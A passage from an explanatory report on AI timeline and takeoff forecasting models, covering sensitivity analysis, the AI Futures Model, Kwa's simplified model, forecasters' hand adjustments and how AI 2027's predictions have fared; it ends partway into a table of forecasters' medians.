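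growth of software efficiency = growth of computing power × m ÷ (β − m)

With the median inputs, this makes software efficiency grow 3.7 times as fast as computing power, measured in orders of magnitude. This multiple is again very sensitive near the threshold. Raising m by 13%, from 0.248 to 0.28, increases it from 3.7 to 8.

Both the AI Futures Model and Forethought's model assume that progress slows as software approaches its limits, which restrains the fastest runs. AI Futures Project describes its new results as less "binary" than those of AI 2027's takeoff model, with fewer very fast and very slow takeoffs, and a brief investigation suggested that growing computing power was the main reason. The results are still somewhat split between fast and slow takeoffs. With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from Automated Coder to superintelligence within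 one year, a 17% chance that this takes one to three years, and a 57% chance that it takes longer.

Real progress may never follow a curve to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It focuses on the time each pass through the feedback loop takes, which would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. On AI 2027's time-horizon curve, the 101st doubling would take about five minutes, which is hardly enough time to train and test a new AI. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* adds that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If successive doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, each is shorter than the last, but the total time has no limit.

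Ruling out infinity barely narrows the gap between the groups, however. If the first doubling takes six months and no doubling can take less than one, 20 doublings take 2.6 years instead of 1.7 when b is 0.7, but they still take 93 years when b is 1.2. The same minimum would delay AI 2027's 20,000-hour horizon by only a few days, because nearly all the doublings before that point already take longer than a month. The curve would no longer reach infinity, but most of the uncertainty about the target would still not show up in the forecast.

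## Finding which assumptions move the date

Forecasters can't investigate every assumption equally well, so they need to know which ones matter most. They can find out through sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input or an equation and measuring how far the result moves. In the published timeline models, a few inputs have most of the influence on the date, but choosing different equations can move it just as far.

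### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method changes one input and holds the others at their central estimates. In the worked example, the central estimates give 6.7 years. The table shows what happens when each input in turn is one standard deviation worse or better:

| Input | One SD worse | One SD better | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (6 ± 1.5 OOMs) | 8.3 years | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |
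| Software growth (0.5 ± 0.2 OOMs a year) | 8.6 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Hardware and spending (0.4 ± 0.1 OOMs a year) | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

An extra 0.1 OOMs a year of software or hardware growth brings the date forward by the same amount. Software growth matters more here only because its range is twice as wide. A ranking of inputs therefore depends on their ranges as well as the equations, and a forecaster who overconfidently gives an input too narrow a range will make it look less important than it is.

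AI 2027's benchmarks-and-gaps method shows how testing too narrow a range of values can hide a forecast's dependence on an assumption. To estimate when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, the forecasters fitted a curve that levels off at a ceiling. They assumed a ceiling of 2.0, tried values from 1.75 to 2.25, and reported that the forecast barely changed. As titotal points out, all of these ceilings are above the target score. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. A ceiling that low may be unrealistic, but the test could not show how much the forecast depended on ruling it out.

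### Shares of the variance

Variances of independent errors add, so a forecaster can also work out each input's share of the total. In the delta method, an input's contribution is its slope times its standard deviation, squared. The contributions are 2.78 for distance, 2.19 for software growth and 0.55 for hardware and spending, for a total of 5.52. Distance therefore accounts for about 50% of the variance, software growth for 40% and hardware and spending for 10%.

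Variance squares each assumption's effect, which makes the differences look larger. Distance moves the date about twice as far as hardware and spending do, but its share of the variance is five times as large. A forecaster who learned the exact distance would remove half of the variance, but the standard deviation would fall only from 2.35 to about 1.7 years.

The shares also depend on the question. AI has arrived after t years if growth times t exceeds the distance. The variance of that margin is 1.5² for distance, (0.2t)² for software and (0.1t)² for hardware and spending, which gives these shares:

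| Question | Distance | Software growth | Hardware and spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI arrive within 3 years? | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| Within 6.7 years? | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Within 15 years? | 17% | 67% | 17% |

Someone who worries about very early arrival should study the distance first. For very late arrival, the growth of software matters most.

### When inputs interact

Changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only when several inputs change together. Suppose AI arrives in five years unless a chip shortage and a stall in algorithms happen together, in which case it takes 25. Either problem alone causes no delay, because progress in chips or algorithms makes up for a problem with the other. If a forecaster starts from the case with neither problem and changes one input at a time, the forecast stays at five years both times. Yet if each problem has an independent 50%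 chance, there is a 25% chance that AI takes 25 years.

Sobol indices, which bear the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol, can detect this. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes them as the recommended practice in sensitivity analysis. The first-order index measures what an input does by itself:

first-order index = variance of the average result for each value of the input ÷ total variance

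The example has four equally likely cases, with arrival after 5, 5, 5 and 25 years. The average is 10 years and the variance is 75. The two cases with a chip shortage average 15 years, and the two without one average 5. These two averages have a variance of 25, so the shortage has a first-order index of 25 ÷ 75, or one third. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) interprets this index as the share of variance that a forecaster can expect to remove by learning the input's true value.

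The total-order index also counts every interaction that involves the input:

total-order index = average variance that remains when all the other inputs are known ÷ total variance

If the forecaster knows that algorithms have not stalled, the shortage makes no difference and the remaining variance is zero. If algorithms have stalled, arrival takes either 5 or 25 years, with a variance of 100. The average is 50, so the total-order index is two thirds. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains that the gap between the first-order and total-order indices measures the interactions. The shortage and the stall each account for a third of the variance on their own, and their interaction accounts for the last third.

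To estimate the indices, a program draws two separate sets of input values, A and B. For each input, it then copies set A but takes that one input's values from B. The total-order index is half the average squared change in the result, divided by the total variance. According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), N draws and p inputs require N × (p + 2) runs of the model. With 1,000 draws, that is 10,000 runs for a model with eight inputs and 35,000 for one with 33. Calculating every interaction separately would be impractical for the larger model, because p inputs have 2ᵖ − 1 indices (*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, 2012), which is over eight billion for 33 inputs.

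Interactions are more likely to matter in large models. If each input can take any value in a range, the possible combinations form a square for two inputs, a cube for three and a higher-dimensional cube for more. The corners are combinations in which several inputs are extreme together, and *Mind the hubris* (2022) points out that they take up more of the space with every input added. The area outside the largest circle that fits in a square is 21% of the square, and the corresponding share for eight inputs is 98%. A forecaster who varies one input at a time, keeping the others at their central values, never tests the combinations in the corners.

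Sobol indices have two limitations that matter for timelines. First, they require a finite variance, which the arrival time lacks if growth can be arbitrarily close to zero. The forecaster can instead analyse whether AI has arrived by a certain year, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, which also handles runs where it never arrives. Second, the shares add up to the total variance only if the inputs are independent. If the two growth rates in the worked example have a correlation of 0.5, about 17% of the variance comes from their tendency to move together and belongs to neither alone. The simplest solution is to treat the two rates as a group, which then accounts for 58% of the variance, compared with 42% for distance.

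### What drives the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson changed each input of the Full Takeoff Model from its conservative to its aggressive value, with the others fixed. Davidson ranks these as the most important for the length of takeoff:

1. How much effective compute it takes to train AGI.
2. The capability gap from 20% to 100% of tasks.
3. How much research speeds up when the number of researchers doubles.
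4. How much software improves for a given amount of research.
5. How much easier research is to automate than other work.
6. How strongly the tasks that still need people hold back research.
7. How far AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer.

Most of the inputs after the top two govern the feedback from AI to research. Spending growth, which affected dates most in the Direct Approach, isn't on the list, partly because the list concerns takeoff. Epoch AI calls the analysis "superficial". The analysis changed one input at a time, so it could not measure interactions between inputs, and the ranges it used for the inputs were largely judgements.

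The capability gap affects the two results in opposite directions. Suppose AGI is 12 OOMs away and effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year until AI can do 20% of tasks. After that, it grows 2.5 times as fast, which is roughly the effect of automation in Davidson's simulations:

| Capability gap | Years until 20% of tasks | Takeoff | Years until all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 18 | 2.4 years | 20.4 |
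| 6 OOMs | 12 | 4.8 years | 16.8 |

The wider gap doubles the length of takeoff but brings full automation forward by 3.6 years, because AI starts to help earlier. Davidson's "conservative" values are conservative about takeoff speed, so a scenario that uses all of them includes a wide gap, which makes AGI arrive earlier. A forecaster who wants a late-arrival scenario needs a different set of values.

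Less obviously, the program also uses the gap to set how much compute the easier tasks need. If AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is 4 OOMs, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and 5% at about 10³⁰·⁶. Raising the AGI requirement to 10³⁹ and the gap to 7 OOMs leaves the 20% point unchanged but lowers the 5% point to 10²⁹·⁵. A forecaster who makes these changes only to make the hardest tasks harder therefore also makes the easiest ones easier, which brings the model's surge in AI investment forward by about two and a half years.

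Some of Davidson's equations affect the date as much as the most influential inputs do. With the same distribution of training requirements, the Full Takeoff Model's median date for AGI is about ten years earlier than that of Bio Anchors. Davidson attributes about six of those years to AI speeding up progress before AGI and two to faster growth in spending on the largest training run. Assuming that AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer makes the best-guess date about five years earlier.

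### Timelines and takeoff in the AI Futures Model

In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, three inputs have the greatest effect on when the Automated Coder arrives: the current doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon an Automated Coder needs, and how much easier or harder each doubling gets. Takeoff is most sensitive to how quickly AI's research judgement improves as effective compute grows. Research speed with unlimited coding labour also matters, largely because it is so uncertain, with the forecasters' 90% interval running from 2 to 201 times the present speed.

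In his note for METR, Kwa gets dates of 2028 and 2049 for the Automated Coder by changing only how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. The later date assumes a pure exponential trend. But the effect depends heavily on the other inputs. According to AI Futures Project, a pure exponential trend with Kokotajlo's values gives 2034, only five years later than his original result. If the horizon also doubles about every four months, as it seemed to in recent data, the date is 2030.

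How much the shape of the trend affects the date depends partly on the required horizon. On the AI 2027 curve, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Removing that speedup delays a 250-hour target by 16 months and a 20,000-hour target by 36 months, because the higher target requires more doublings. A forecaster who published only one of these delays would mislead readers about how much the shape matters.

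The same input also seems to affect takeoff, since takeoff in the model is slower when the Automated Coder arrives later. A forecaster can test whether the effect is direct by changing a different input to get about the same arrival date. If each doubling is only 1% easier than the last, the Automated Coder arrives in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. If the forecaster restores the original value and instead raises the present doubling time to 9.5 months, the dates are December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff lasts about four years and two months in both cases, so most of the effect seems to come from the later start, when computing power grows more slowly.

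### Two curves that fit the same data

Changing the inputs can't reveal what would happen with different equations. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements of time horizons. Both have three adjustable numbers and start from a horizon of 9.5 minutes in 2025. In one, the first doubling takes 0.3855 years and each later doubling takes 8.38% less time than the one before. In the other, which titotal calls "quadexp", the number of doublings after t years is 2.17t + 0.1t², so growth speeds up more gently. These formulas give the following horizons:

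| Years from 2025 starting point | Shrinking doubling times | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| −4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| +2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| +3 | 4 working months | 27 hours |
| +4 | about 800 working years | 5 working weeks |
| +4.6 | infinite | about 4 working months |

For the six years before 2025, the curves never differ by more than about a fifth of a doubling, far too little to tell them apart using the data. By 2030, one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of formula, so a forecaster who picked one curve would miss most of it, even after carefully estimating ranges for the curve's three parameters.

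titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with plausible arguments about which data points to trust. The dates show when each reaches the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need:

| Assumption about the trend | Jurkovic's target | Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
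| The fast exponential trend of 2024 and 2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal doesn't consider the six equally likely. New data can rule some of them out, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters still expected even the weaker Automated Coder to lie in the future, which counts against the fastest curve. But a forecaster has to assign probabilities to the remaining curves, and past horizons give little help with that.

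### Where five years came from

Changing a model's equations can move its forecast by years. With median inputs and a superexponential trend, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved five years, from January 2027 in the AI 2027 time-horizon model to December 2031 in the AI Futures Model. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to the weaker effect of early automation in the newer model. It attributes about one year each to new input estimates (mainly for the time horizon), slower growth of computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need.

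Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from new data on AI's abilities, which showed 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old median inputs predicted. The two years for weaker automation come from the new model making software improvements harder to find over time and giving AI systems short of a superhuman coder a smaller effect on research. The bug in the old program accounts for half of that reduction in effect, and a more optimistic method of filling in the intermediate values accounts for the rest.

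The size of the shift also depends on which old forecast is the starting point. The old model's exponential version gave September 2028, only 3.25 years before the new date. The forecasters used the superexponential version because it is more comparable to the new model, whose median inputs also produce a superexponential trend.

A breakdown of this kind is only approximate when the changes interact. In the worked example, lengthening the distance from 6 to 7.5 OOMs and slowing growth from 0.9 to 0.6 OOMs a year together delay arrival by 5.8 years. The longer distance appears to cause 1.7 of those years if the forecaster changes it first, but 2.5 if the forecaster changes growth first. A forecaster can try several orders and report the range.

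Kokotajlo expects arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more for now than evidence about the inputs. That seems right, since so much of the timeline revision came from changes to the equations.

### Kwa's smaller model

If the results depend so much on modelling choices, one useful test is to build a much simpler model and see whether it gives a similar answer. Thomas Kwa did this in February 2026 with two equations. The first calculates how fast software efficiency, S, improves:

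S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does half of all the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponent α controls how much extra labour helps, ζ controls how much extra computing power helps, and β controls how quickly improvements get harder to find.

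The second equation calculates the automated share from effective compute, C × S:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. Each time effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/v), x rises by 1. Starting from E, this raises f, the share of tasks AI can do, from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3%, but never quite to 100%.

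Kwa lists eight assumptions, five of which have ranges:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the two exponents, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of finding improvements, β | 0.3 to 1 |
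| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows gradually |

When each input is drawn independently from its range, the median date for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. Kwa puts little weight on the exact date, because he hasn't thought much about the exact input values.

A hand calculation comes close to this date. If AI does 37.5% of tasks now, reaching 99% means raising x by 5.1. The distance in OOMs is 5.1 × (1/v) ÷ 2.3. Fivefold growth in software and 2.6-fold growth in computing power add up to 1.11 OOMs a year, so without any change in that pace:

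| Slowness of automation, 1/v | Distance to 99% | Arrival at the 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.3 OOMs | start of 2029 |
| 2.85 (middle of the range) | 6.3 | late 2031 |
| 4.2 | 9.3 | mid-2034 |

Kwa's model essentially divides a distance by a speed. The simulation gives later dates in the slow cases, partly because computing power grows more slowly after 2029.

#### Which inputs matter

In his sensitivity analysis, Kwa set one input to a series of values and sampled the others from their ranges each time. This is better than fixing the others at their central estimates because it averages over many combinations. Slower automation and a higher β delayed the median date the most, and the other inputs had modest effects.

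β matters because, in the first equation, each tenfold gain in software efficiency slows further growth by a factor of 10^β unless research increases. The factor is two if β is 0.3 and ten if β is 1. Labour's share matters little because both labour and computing power increase quickly. If automation and hiring raise labour per task twentyfold and computing power also grows twentyfold, research output rises by the same amount whatever labour's share is.

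Kwa found that a β of 0.9 gives a median of only 2034, whereas slow automation alone can push the median past 2036 if 1/v exceeds 3.6. If the distribution for 1/v peaks in the middle of its range, about 10% of draws are above that level. Kwa's summary, that dates after 2036 need both slow automation and a high β, is therefore a little too strong.

### Does the simpler model confirm the larger one?

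Kwa finds the AI Futures Model's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications". His own model has no time horizons, no separate treatment of research judgement and no full automation, yet it still predicts very powerful AI in the 2030s. In most of his simulations, AI efficiency increases between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold by 2035. This is good evidence that fast progress doesn't depend on the superexponential time horizon, the most disputed part of the AI Futures Model.

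His choices also mostly push the date later. He assumes that AI never automates all research and that progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another. But his first equation pushes the date earlier, because unlimited computing power would give unlimited progress even with a fixed amount of labour, which isn't possible in the AI Futures Model. He argues that this hardly matters, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he studies.

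Still, the two models aren't independent. Kwa based his on the AI Futures Model, took many of his input values from existing forecasts, and made his path for computing power after 2030 resemble that model's. If computing power grows more slowly than in either model, both will be wrong. Kwa changed the inputs as well as the equations. His range for β starts at 0.3, close to the AI Futures Model's median of 0.315, so in nearly all of his runs improvements get harder to find more quickly than they do at that median. Similar dates from the two models could partly reflect changes that offset each other.

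The model also can't predict how fast takeoff will be after AI has automated research, because it doesn't represent superhuman research judgement. Like the AI Futures Model, it leaves out AI's effect on the wider economy. It assumes that automation follows the same S-shaped curve all the way to 99%. On that curve, each rise of 1 in x eventually cuts the work left for people by about 63%. If the last tasks were so hard that each rise cut it by only 30%, x would have to rise by 11 instead of 4.6 to get from 50% to 99% automation. We can't tell which is right from data on the first half of the curve.

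Kwa's model supports the claim that AI could automate nearly all AI research by the mid-2030s without superexponential growth in time horizon. It supports a narrow range of dates much less strongly, because it holds three important inputs and one S-shaped curve fixed.

### When more detail helps

Adding detail to a model improves it if leaving the detail out amounts to assuming something false. The AI 2027 model in effect assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, which is clearly wrong, even though nobody knows how quickly they get harder. Leaving out the computing power that experiments need also amounts to a false assumption.

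Adding detail to a model often makes its forecast less certain because, as *Mind the hubris* explains, each new uncertain input adds ways for the result to vary. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example realises that the supply of training data could speed up or slow down growth, with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15 OOMs a year. Including this effect raises the standard deviation of the arrival time from 2.35 to 2.6 years. The earlier forecast was narrower because it treated the effect as exactly zero. If a detailed model is too slow to run with many combinations of inputs, its forecasters may miss the extra uncertainty and report a result that looks more precise than it is.

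Adding detail makes a forecast worse when it replaces one uncertain quantity with several that are harder to estimate. The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from the future date when AI reaches the top of RE-Bench, so the forecasters have to guess what the time horizon, its doubling time and the research speed-up will be on that date. titotal sees no reason for this step, since METR's measurements already provide a starting point in the present. The simulation also uses dates the forecasters chose themselves instead of the curve they fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland told titotal that the fit "informed" those dates, but the dates differ substantially from the fit's results.

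The small number of data points is another limit. titotal counts 11 measurements of time horizons, and the full AI 2027 time-horizon model has at least nine inputs. With so many adjustable numbers, very different combinations can match the same history. METR's researchers fitted only a simple exponential, and titotal thinks they were right. But using an exponential also assumes, among other things, that AI will not speed up its own development. That may be a reasonable simplification when forecasting the next year or two, but it leaves out one of the main effects in a forecast that runs until AI does nearly all the research.

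A sensitivity analysis can help a forecaster decide which details to keep. If an input's total-order index is close to zero, the forecaster can fix that input at its central value with almost no effect on the forecast. The first-order index is a less safe guide because it misses inputs that matter only in combination with others. Better data is worth collecting for inputs with high indices. If no data can separate two of these inputs, it may be better to replace them with the single quantity that people can measure.

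Even then, the measurements have to be precise. In Kwa's model, two measurements of the automated share are enough to calculate 1/v, the slowness of automation. Suppose AI could do 20% of research tasks at the start of a year and 37.5% at the end, while effective compute grew by 1.11 OOMs. Then 1/v would be 2.9, near the middle of Kwa's range. If the share at the end of the year was really 30%, 1/v would be 4.8, and if it was 50%, 1/v would be 1.9. Those two values lead to arrival dates years apart. To distinguish them, researchers would need to tell whether AI makes people 1.4 times or twice as productive.

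## Adjusting, reporting and checking the final forecast

Every model leaves something out, so forecasters usually adjust a simulation's dates by hand and call the result their "all-things-considered" forecast. These adjustments can move the dates by years, and readers can judge them only if the forecaster also publishes the unadjusted dates.

### Adjusting for what the model leaves out

With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. AI Futures Project reports that Lifland moved these to mid-2032 and 2085. The model assumes that training data improves as fast as algorithms do, and he thought a shortage of data might slow AI more than this assumption implies. He also expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. The previous model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder,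 and he had moved that to 2030 on instinct. By December 2025, he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

Unknown mistakes are a good reason to widen a forecast. They justify a later median only if they are more likely to have made the date too early than too late, and Lifland had one previous model as evidence for that. Evidence since then has suggested the opposite. By November 2026 he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

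Lifland adjusted the model's takeoff forecast to be faster. He raised the chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept the model's median for timelines but widened the range on both sides, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still no AGI in 2050.

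Halstead's cuts in August 2026, from 70% to 60% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, were partly an allowance for unknown errors. He was also concerned that AI's judgement and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill and so become the bottleneck. He didn't use a formula, but this one makes such an adjustment easier to examine:

adjusted probability = trust in the model × model's probability + (1 − trust) × fallback probability

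Halstead's numbers fit 75% trust in the model and a fallback forecast of 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035. They also fit 80% trust and a fallback of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. A forecaster who writes the adjustment as a trust level and a fallback forecast has to state what they expect if the model is wrong, so other people can dispute that expectation.

Halstead adjusted takeoff (here, the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI) separately in each run. To allow for AI speeding up chip research, he limited takeoff to at most two, five or ten years, or set no limit, with equal probability. A 20-year takeoff therefore had a 25% chance of staying that long. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum takeoff, in case AI research includes slow steps that the model ignores.

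### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

By August 2026 the forecasters no longer wanted to rely on the time horizon alone, because nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Lifland and colleagues added two other measures and combined all three, with each forecaster choosing the weights:

- Time horizon: the forecasters extrapolate it to the length they think an Automated Coder needs. It is easier to measure than coding uplift, and it reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does.
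- Coding uplift: they extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They give this method the most weight, because the required value is less uncertain and the growth looks closer to exponential.
- Revenue: they guess how much the leading AI developer will earn when it first has an Automated Coder. Its revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

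AI was gaining about 15 points a year on that index, which implies that revenue grows tenfold a year. The forecasters expected a slowdown and used fivefold to sevenfold. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the date by about 15 months.

The simple version of the uplift method needs no simulation. With Kokotajlo's inputs, uplift has to rise from 2 to 20, so the gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings of five months each, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028. The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same:

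| Change | Doublings needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.2 | June 2029 |

Both values for present uplift come from published evidence. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study of programmers, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. The required uplift of 32 is the full model's median.

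Staff surveys also provide evidence about the doubling time. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or one doubling about every two months. Part of the rise came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's long-run trend, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. The staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had the impression that growth was slower.

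### What agreement between methods is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs without working out what dates they would produce, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. His final forecast was slightly narrower than the model's.

Agreement between the methods justifies more confidence if their errors are independent. Suppose there are three methods, and the error of each has a standard deviation of two years. The error of their average has a standard deviation of 1.2 years if the errors are independent, but 1.8 years if each pair has a correlation of 0.7.

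A high correlation seems likely. The methods differ in how they set the effective compute an Automated Coder needs, but then use the same model. If that model's projection of computing power is too high, all three dates are too early. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder around 2028 can easily pick a time horizon, an uplift and a revenue that produce that date, even without calculating it. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland also saw the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift inputs.

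Combining the methods doesn't narrow the forecast by itself. The program mixes the three distributions instead of averaging the dates, and for a mixture:

variance of the mixture = average variance within the methods + variance between their average dates

If each method has a standard deviation of two years and all three have the same average date, the mixture's standard deviation is also two years. With equal weights and average dates of 2028, 2030 and 2032, it is 2.6 years. Methods that disagree widen the mixture, but they never make it narrower than themselves by agreeing, so Kokotajlo had to add his extra confidence by hand. That confidence would have been better justified if a different person had chosen each method's inputs without seeing the other results.

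### What a published forecast should state

A forecast date is hard to interpret without the conditions it assumes. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documentation implied that the forecasters had allowed for political slowdowns, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Part of the difference between an earlier forecast and a later one could therefore come from a change in the conditions assumed.

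Readers who want an unconditional probability have to account for the chance of a slowdown themselves. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. The chance of a slowdown is hard to estimate. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that AI forecasters have a much better record on capabilities than on politics, and that politics increasingly determines what happens.

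The forecast should also give the whole range. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses one of Kokotajlo's forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI as an example. The most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Forethought warns that people who hear "4 years" will understand roughly three to five years. Dividing the forecast by US presidential terms shows the spread more clearly, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later.

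The title of *AI 2027* caused this kind of misunderstanding. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and other team members had later medians. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year. Seven months after publication, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that their medians had been somewhat later.

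A median and an early percentile don't show the chance that AI takes many decades or never arrives, so the forecaster should state that separately, as Kokotajlo did with his 6% for 2050. Readers also need to know which inputs are guesses. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its inputs are supported by data and that the rest are intuitive. Even in the three-input uplift model, every number depends partly on judgement.

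For the worked example with a distance of 6 OOMs, a complete statement could be as short as this:

> If nobody deliberately slows AI development, there is an 80% chance that AI reaches the milestone between 4.2 and 10.7 years from now. The median is 6.7 years, and there is a 2% chance that it takes more than 15 years. The growth rates extend recent trends, and the distance to the milestone is a judgement. The range doesn't allow for AI speeding up research or for errors in the equations.

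### Are exact probabilities justified?

Some critics think even a wide distribution claims too much knowledge. In an online exchange about the AI Futures Model, one of them described a forecaster who can find no reason to prefer 40 or 50 as an input's median. The critic thought choosing 45 would hide the problem, and would instead keep every value the forecaster can't rule out and report all the resulting forecasts. The critic didn't think every date was equally defensible, and considered 2060 too late for a median.

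In the uplift model, for example, a forecaster with no reason to prefer any doubling time from four to eight months can only place the central date between January 2028 and June 2029. Putting a single distribution on the doubling time would give one median, but that median would depend on an arbitrary choice of distribution.

The model's builders agreed that nobody can determine the inputs precisely. They thought the work was still useful because it gives people a framework for thinking about timelines and shows the reasoning behind a forecast more clearly than words alone. The critic accepted that the model made the reasoning clearer, but thought a range of forecasts would be even more transparent.

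The critic has a point about presentation, since a probability such as 57% looks more precise than its inputs. But the ends of a range are also judgements, and someone dividing a budget between early and late scenarios needs weights for them. A forecaster can run the simulation with exact distributions, repeat it with other defensible ones, and report how much the probability changes.

### How the forecasts have done so far

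Nobody can check the published models' final dates yet, but people can compare their intermediate predictions with events. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI around 2040 with his original settings. With updated data on computing power and algorithms, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. This suggests the growth rates were the main problem in 2023, though it doesn't prove the equations are right.

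*AI 2027* is easier to check because it contains many dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. The result depended on how they averaged. Averaging within categories first gave 58% to 66%, while the mean of the individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. By August, with more data, the forecasters' estimate was 70% to 90%.

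Dividing the scenario's time to a milestone by the observed pace gives a new date for that milestone. In the scenario, full coding automation comes around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it takes 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, which gives December 2027. At 70% the date is October 2027, and at 90% it is March 2027. This calculation assumes that the pace stays constant and that the graded quantities are the ones that matter. In August, AI's speed-up of research was much further behind the scenario than most other measures were. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects, which it had not done.

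Most other forecasters predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. He rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

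The medians of its two main timeline forecasters moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
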